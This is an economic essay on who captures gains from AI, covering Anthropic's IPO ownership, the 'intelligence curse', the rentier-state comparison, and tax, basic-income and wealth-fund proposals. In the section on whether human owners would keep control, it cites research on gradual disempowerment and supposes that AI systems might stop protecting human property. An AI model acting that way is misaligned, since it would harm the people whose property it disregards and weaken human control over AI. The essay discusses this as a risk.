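Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was privately owned until it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Each of the seven co-founders had about 240 million shares at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was about 1.4% of the company, counting shares not yet issued,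 and would be worth $20 billion at the offering price. The co-founders have pledged to give most of this wealth away.

Voting power in the company is separate from the right to its profits. Amazon and Google hold shares in it that carry no vote. The co-founders own only about a tenth of it but keep control through a single special share. Measuring who receives the profits of AI would therefore leave out much about who decides what AI companies do.

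After the stock market listing, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in a leading AI company. This weakens the claim that AI returns stay in private markets, but the largest gains had already gone to earlier investors. Investors in the last private round, in May and June, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share and had gained 41% by November. Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion for stakes worth $308 billion.

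Public shareholders shared in those gains by owning Amazon and Google stock. Amazon's stakes in private companies gained $62.9 billion in value from January to September 2026, and Lichtenberg attributes most of that to Anthropic. Microsoft's shareholders have a similar indirect stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27%, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest.

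When public companies make such gains, people share in them only in proportion to the stock they own. Suppose American households owned all of Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the proportions shown in the table. The poorer half would then have received about $2.6 billion of the two companies' $260 billion gain on Anthropic, or around $40 per household. The richest 1% would have received about $140 billion.

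### Competition and the profits from AI

Owners of an AI company profit only if the company can keep some of the value it creates, and competition makes that difficult. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 on an index of model ability, compared with 44 for the company's stronger Muse Wonder, but cost about a fiftieth as much per task, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026). Chinese companies also publish models that anyone can download and run, and the best of these are only some months behind the leading models. A company can charge high prices for its newest model, but competitors will probably soon force it to lower them.

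Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this so far. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

Much of the money goes to companies that supply computing. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses what it pays for, according to Lichtenberg. Cloud companies also take a fee on sales through their marketplaces, which brought in 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that lasting profits will go to owners of scarce inputs, such as grid connections, gas turbines and transformers. That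 would repeat the railroad pattern, in which owners of complementary assets did better than the developers.

One quarter's loss is weak evidence that AI companies will never be very profitable. Anthropic had an operating profit the quarter before, and companies often lose money while they build capacity. Investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized revenue because they expect large profits later. Even if they're wrong, early owners who sell at that price will keep their gains.

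A small business that gets good legal advice from AI for a few cents is better off, and so are its customers, but neither owns any more of the economy than before. Daco notes that in the 1990s a few technology companies took most of the early gains, and that productivity and wages then rose more widely as cheaper software spread. He sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same course. The wider gains also depended on companies needing workers to use the software.

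### Forecasts

Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh looked at economists' forecasts for the labor market in 2026 and found disagreement in every direction, Imas told Patel. Imas would rather use prediction markets, which combine many people's forecasts, than trust any one economist, because the profession has a poor forecasting record. He cites David Ricardo, who worried two centuries ago that machines would put everyone out of work. Ricardo was right that machines would take over many of the jobs he knew, but he didn't foresee the new ones.

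AI researchers' forecasts are mostly about when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Trammell and Patel cite, 2,778 researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2058, and a median date just after 2100. Many would probably give earlier dates now because AI has advanced so much since then.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh expect AI to make the United States much richer and bring prices down, according to Roytburg. Daco says labor's share of income could fall below 50%. Both forecasts could come true, because total income can grow while labor's share of it shrinks.

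A worse outcome for workers would be losing their jobs without the economy becoming much richer. Molly Kinder, who studies work and AI, calls a slow version of this the "messy middle," in which people drift into lower-paid jobs and no single shock is large enough to count as an emergency. Trammell thinks it could happen, but only in a narrow range of cases. AI good enough to replace that many people would probably also make the economy grow fast, unless it cost only slightly less than the workers it replaced.

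## Whether governments would entrench the gap or reduce it

The forces described so far determine who earns income before governments tax and spend. People disagree about whether a government would want to share that income widely once machines did all the work, and whether it would be able to.

### Laine's argument

Laine's December 2024 post starts from the premise that money can't reliably buy talent today. A rich person who wants an ambitious project done has to find exceptional people, often can't judge who they are, and may fail to persuade them. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he founded the rocket company Blue Origin, but SpaceX, founded two years later, became far more successful. SpaceX also raised a lot of outside money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talent. AI that can do the work removes this limit, because anyone who can pay for the computing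 can run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher without having to persuade it.

People without capital would then lose their main way to rise, since investors could fund hundreds of AI-run startups instead of backing talented founders. Laine expects science and intellectual life to close to newcomers too, and thinks politics may stay open longest because voters want human politicians.

States would also lose a reason to care about their people. Since the industrial revolution, countries that educated their citizens and left them fairly free have tended to become richer and stronger. Workers could also strike and soldiers could refuse orders, but neither threat would mean much if AI ran the economy and the army. Laine doesn't expect voters to force equality either, citing Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), which finds that large reductions in inequality have come from mass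 war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. People who hold capital when AI replaces labor would therefore keep a permanent advantage.

Laine's main concern in the post is human agency. He worries that powerful institutions would no longer need people, and that a society in which nobody could rise would stop changing. He does not mainly predict poverty, and calculates that if American billionaires' wealth grew about 70,000-fold, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. He later complained that readers had focused on whether to save money before AGI and on inequality between people.

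One reply is that technology has always displaced the powerful. Once AI makes intelligence cheap, value will move to whatever is still scarce, perhaps energy, land or permits, and today's owners may hold the wrong assets. This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI founders will stay dominant. But the shift would help people without capital much less. They can't buy the scarce assets either, while an investor with a broad portfolio probably owns some already.

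### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine generalized the point about states as the "intelligence curse". They claim that states and companies that live on income from AI lose their reason to invest in people. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate more senior jobs. Governments would then invest less in people as their tax revenue came to depend on AI instead of wages.

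They draw a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their people's work. In theory, officials in these states can use the unearned income to avoid building institutions and to suppress demands for democracy, as the Policy Center for the New South's *Africa and the New Rentier Effect* (2019) explains. In Equatorial Guinea, an extreme case, oil made the country one of the richest in Africa per person, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979.

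Rentier states often do share the money. According to the Belfer Center, Iraq's government employs about 40% of the workforce and pays twice what private employers do. The center describes this as a blunt way of handing out oil income rather than payment for productive work. Citizens of the richer Gulf monarchies live well but have little say in how they are governed. A similar outcome after AGI would address worries about poverty but not Laine's worry about agency.

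Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It found its large oil fields in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service. The state taxes oil profits heavily and puts the money in a fund that invests only abroad and is now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. A spending rule limits how much the government can normally take out each year. This fits the conclusion of *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse*, which attributes the damage to the behavior that resource income encourages and proposes impartial institutions to limit that behavior.

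The statistical evidence is more divided than the comparison suggests. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can be misleading about the cause, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Some of their results linked greater reliance to more democracy. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the long record mixes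 two eras. Foreign companies kept much of the oil income before the 1970s, and governments kept much of it afterward. They found that oil became an obstacle to democracy only in the second era.

If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who collects the income from AI, because oil seems to have caused political damage once governments could fund themselves from it. But the dispute is still open, and no oil state closely resembles a fully automated economy. Even the richest oil states needed people as soldiers, police and officials, so their history may understate the danger. Norway still taxes wages heavily and depends on its workers, so it doesn't show that democracy would survive if workers weren't needed. However, much of the income from AI will probably be earned in countries that are already democracies, and democracies that found oil have mostly remained democratic.

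Drago and Laine want technical defenses against AI catastrophes, so that fear of misuse doesn't become a reason to give a few institutions control of AI. They also want AI that ordinary people control and that makes them more productive, along with stronger democratic institutions. Making people more productive would help only temporarily, at best, if AGI can eventually do everything better without a person involved.

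Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about redistribution, provided democracy survives. Governments now hesitate to equalize incomes because people who keep less of their pay may work less. If nobody's work were needed, that objection would disappear, and voters could share income far more equally without shrinking output. This argument is largely compatible with Laine's, who doubts that voters would keep their influence. Both views are reasons to settle how to share the income while workers can still bargain.

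### Whether human owners would keep control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even the owners of AI could lose control, without any AI system rebelling. The arguments so far have assumed that owners will decide what to do with their machines. Economies, governments and cultures serve human needs partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and audiences. Each decision to give a task to AI may be sensible, but together these decisions remove that dependence. An owner who insists on understanding every decision will lose to a rival who lets AI systems decide. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this the baseline outcome even if every AI system does what its user wants.

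In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a calmer future in which computer emulations of human brains do nearly all the work and the economy doubles every month or so. Wages fall below what a person needs to live on, but people start out owning enough of the economy to live comfortably as retirees. People with no assets, insurance or generous relatives could starve. Hanson expects property rights to hold because the emulations would rely on the same laws to deal with one another, so seizing human property would put their own at risk.

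Retirees today are a weaker precedent than they seem. Younger people expect to be old themselves, many have retired parents, and retirees vote in large numbers. AI systems might have none of these reasons to protect human property. Hanson's point about shared laws still has some force, but a legal system can protect property in general and make an exception for one group, as colonial governments often did. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, concentrated human ownership might not be permanent, because the owners could lose their wealth too.

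### Taxing capital or spending

A progressive tax on capital can limit the gap directly. In the earlier example, where one group's holdings grew 8% a year and everyone else's grew 6%, an annual tax of about 1.9% on the group's wealth would stop its lead from widening. After a single 5% levy, the lead would return to its previous size in less than three years.

Owners can escape such a tax by moving themselves or their investments. Data centers and power plants are hard to move once built, but AI hardware wears out so quickly that owners regularly choose where to put its replacement. If many countries levied the tax together, owners would have fewer places to go, though each country would gain by staying out. Governments could tax capital gains instead, but the United States generally taxes a gain only when the owner sells, so a founder who never sells can avoid the tax for life.

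The second cost is slower growth, which could matter more after full automation because reinvestment alone would drive growth. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and owners reinvest all of it. If the government takes 30% of that return and people spend the money, growth falls to 7% a year, and after 50 years the economy is about a quarter of the size it would have been without the tax. The loss disappears if the government invests the revenue as productively as the owners would have.

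A consumption tax does not discourage saving, because people pay only when they spend. It would tax billionaires' spending on yachts and human musicians but collect little from the persistent savers Trammell worries about most. Their fortunes, and any political influence that came with them, would keep growing until someone spent the money.

### Cash, capital and insurance

Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, is the simplest way to replace lost wages. The best American evidence on regular cash payments comes from a trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund. Starting in 2020, the trial gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 $50 a month.

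Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their yearly income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent more, largely on housing, food and transport. A companion study of household finances found that both their savings and their debts grew, leaving their net worth almost unchanged.

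The trial's finding on net worth suggests that a modest cash income doesn't turn people into owners. That is more relevant here than the trial's most debated result, the effect on work, which would hardly matter in an economy that didn't need workers. The trial couldn't show what happens without wages, because recipients could still take jobs, and most did. A thousand people are also too few to change rents, prices or pay, and nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments, which recipients knew would stop.

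Above all, a trial can't show whether people would be safe if a government could cut their only income. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still had jobs to fall back on and could vote against him.

Universal basic capital gives everyone an ownership share in productive assets, either instead of cash or alongside it. An individual account is harder for a government to cancel than next month's payment, and its value rises if AI makes capital more profitable. But it is hard to know which assets to choose. Shares in AI companies could do badly if profits go to suppliers of energy or chips, while a broad fund would include many companies that AI might ruin. Ownership could also become concentrated if people sell their shares. After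 Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent that but leave people unable to use their capital in an emergency.

Hanson has proposed insurance that pays out if machines take most jobs. An ordinary insurer might go bankrupt if that happened, so he suggests splitting a fund of shares into two claims, one that pays only if most jobs disappear by a set date and one that pays only if they don't. People worried about their jobs could buy the first from investors who think mass job loss is unlikely. The price should be low while most investors are skeptical, but would rise as AGI seemed nearer. The people who most need the insurance may be least able to afford it, so governments might have to buy it for them.

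*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. A company gives up little by promising this now, because 1% of world output is over $1 trillion a year, far more than any company has earned. But such a high threshold leaves smaller fortunes untouched, and a company could stay below it while its suppliers or customers took the gains. The promise also might not be honored. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

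### What the companies offer and what voters chose

OpenAI now openly supports redistribution. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests relying more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income (Fortune, 2026) and creating a public wealth fund in which every citizen would have a stake (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*), but calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory." By July the company was in early talks to give the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would equal a one-time sum of about $150 per American.

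Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes, if AI permanently reduces demand for labor (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his essay would start earlier. It would extend the investment accounts that the federal government now opens for newborns to all working-age adults, and allow AI company shares to fund them. Anthropic concedes that such accounts grow too slowly to offset permanent job losses that come soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been less specific. In 2025 he told the Guardian that AI could bring great abundance and that distributing it fairly was a political question.

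None of these proposals obliges a company to pay anything. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised something more concrete, to give away 80% of their wealth. Such pledges are usually moral commitments, not contracts. The donors also choose who benefits, and Anthropic's co-founders could give away their stock without losing control of the company.

Governments can impose obligations, and several tried to in 2026. The table is based on ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

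| Measure | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Proposition 40 | Taxes billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | 52% of voters rejected it |
| California Proposition 42 | Bars the state from taxing financial assets in future | Voters narrowly approved it |
| Washington income tax | Takes 9.9% of household income over $1 million | Voters upheld it |
| Colorado income tax | Raises rates with income, to 8.4% over $1 million | Voters adopted it |
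| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Moves 50% of the stock of certain AI companies into a public fund | Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in June |

According to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a first dividend of 5% would pay everyone in the United States about $1,000. American workers' pay and benefits come to more than $40,000 per resident, so the fund would have to grow more than fortyfold to replace them. If the AI companies paid no dividends and the fund raised cash by selling 5% of its shares each year, it would lose half its shares in under 14 years. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

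President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Prospect reports that economists warn the United States, which already runs a deficit, would have to borrow to pay for such a fund. That is a good objection to buying shares but not to Sanders's plan, which takes them without payment. A harder problem for both plans is that a government that owns part of the AI companies gains when they grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. The American Action Forum expects such a government to protect those companies from competitors. Public ownership could therefore create the dependence on AI income that Drago and Laine fear. Norway reduces that risk by investing its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, and an American fund could similarly trade its AI shares for a broad portfolio.

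California's vote gives some support to Laine's doubts about democratic leveling. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat Proposition 40 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*), and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Opposition from the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and warnings that billionaires would take their income tax payments elsewhere also contributed to its defeat. The vote was still close, and in the same election voters in three states, including California, supported higher taxes on large incomes. Those taxes miss gains that owners never turn into income, and most AI fortunes have grown through such gains so far. Supporters of Proposition 40 have talked of trying again in 2028, but state lawmakers can't override Proposition 42, so supporters would have to persuade voters to undo it.
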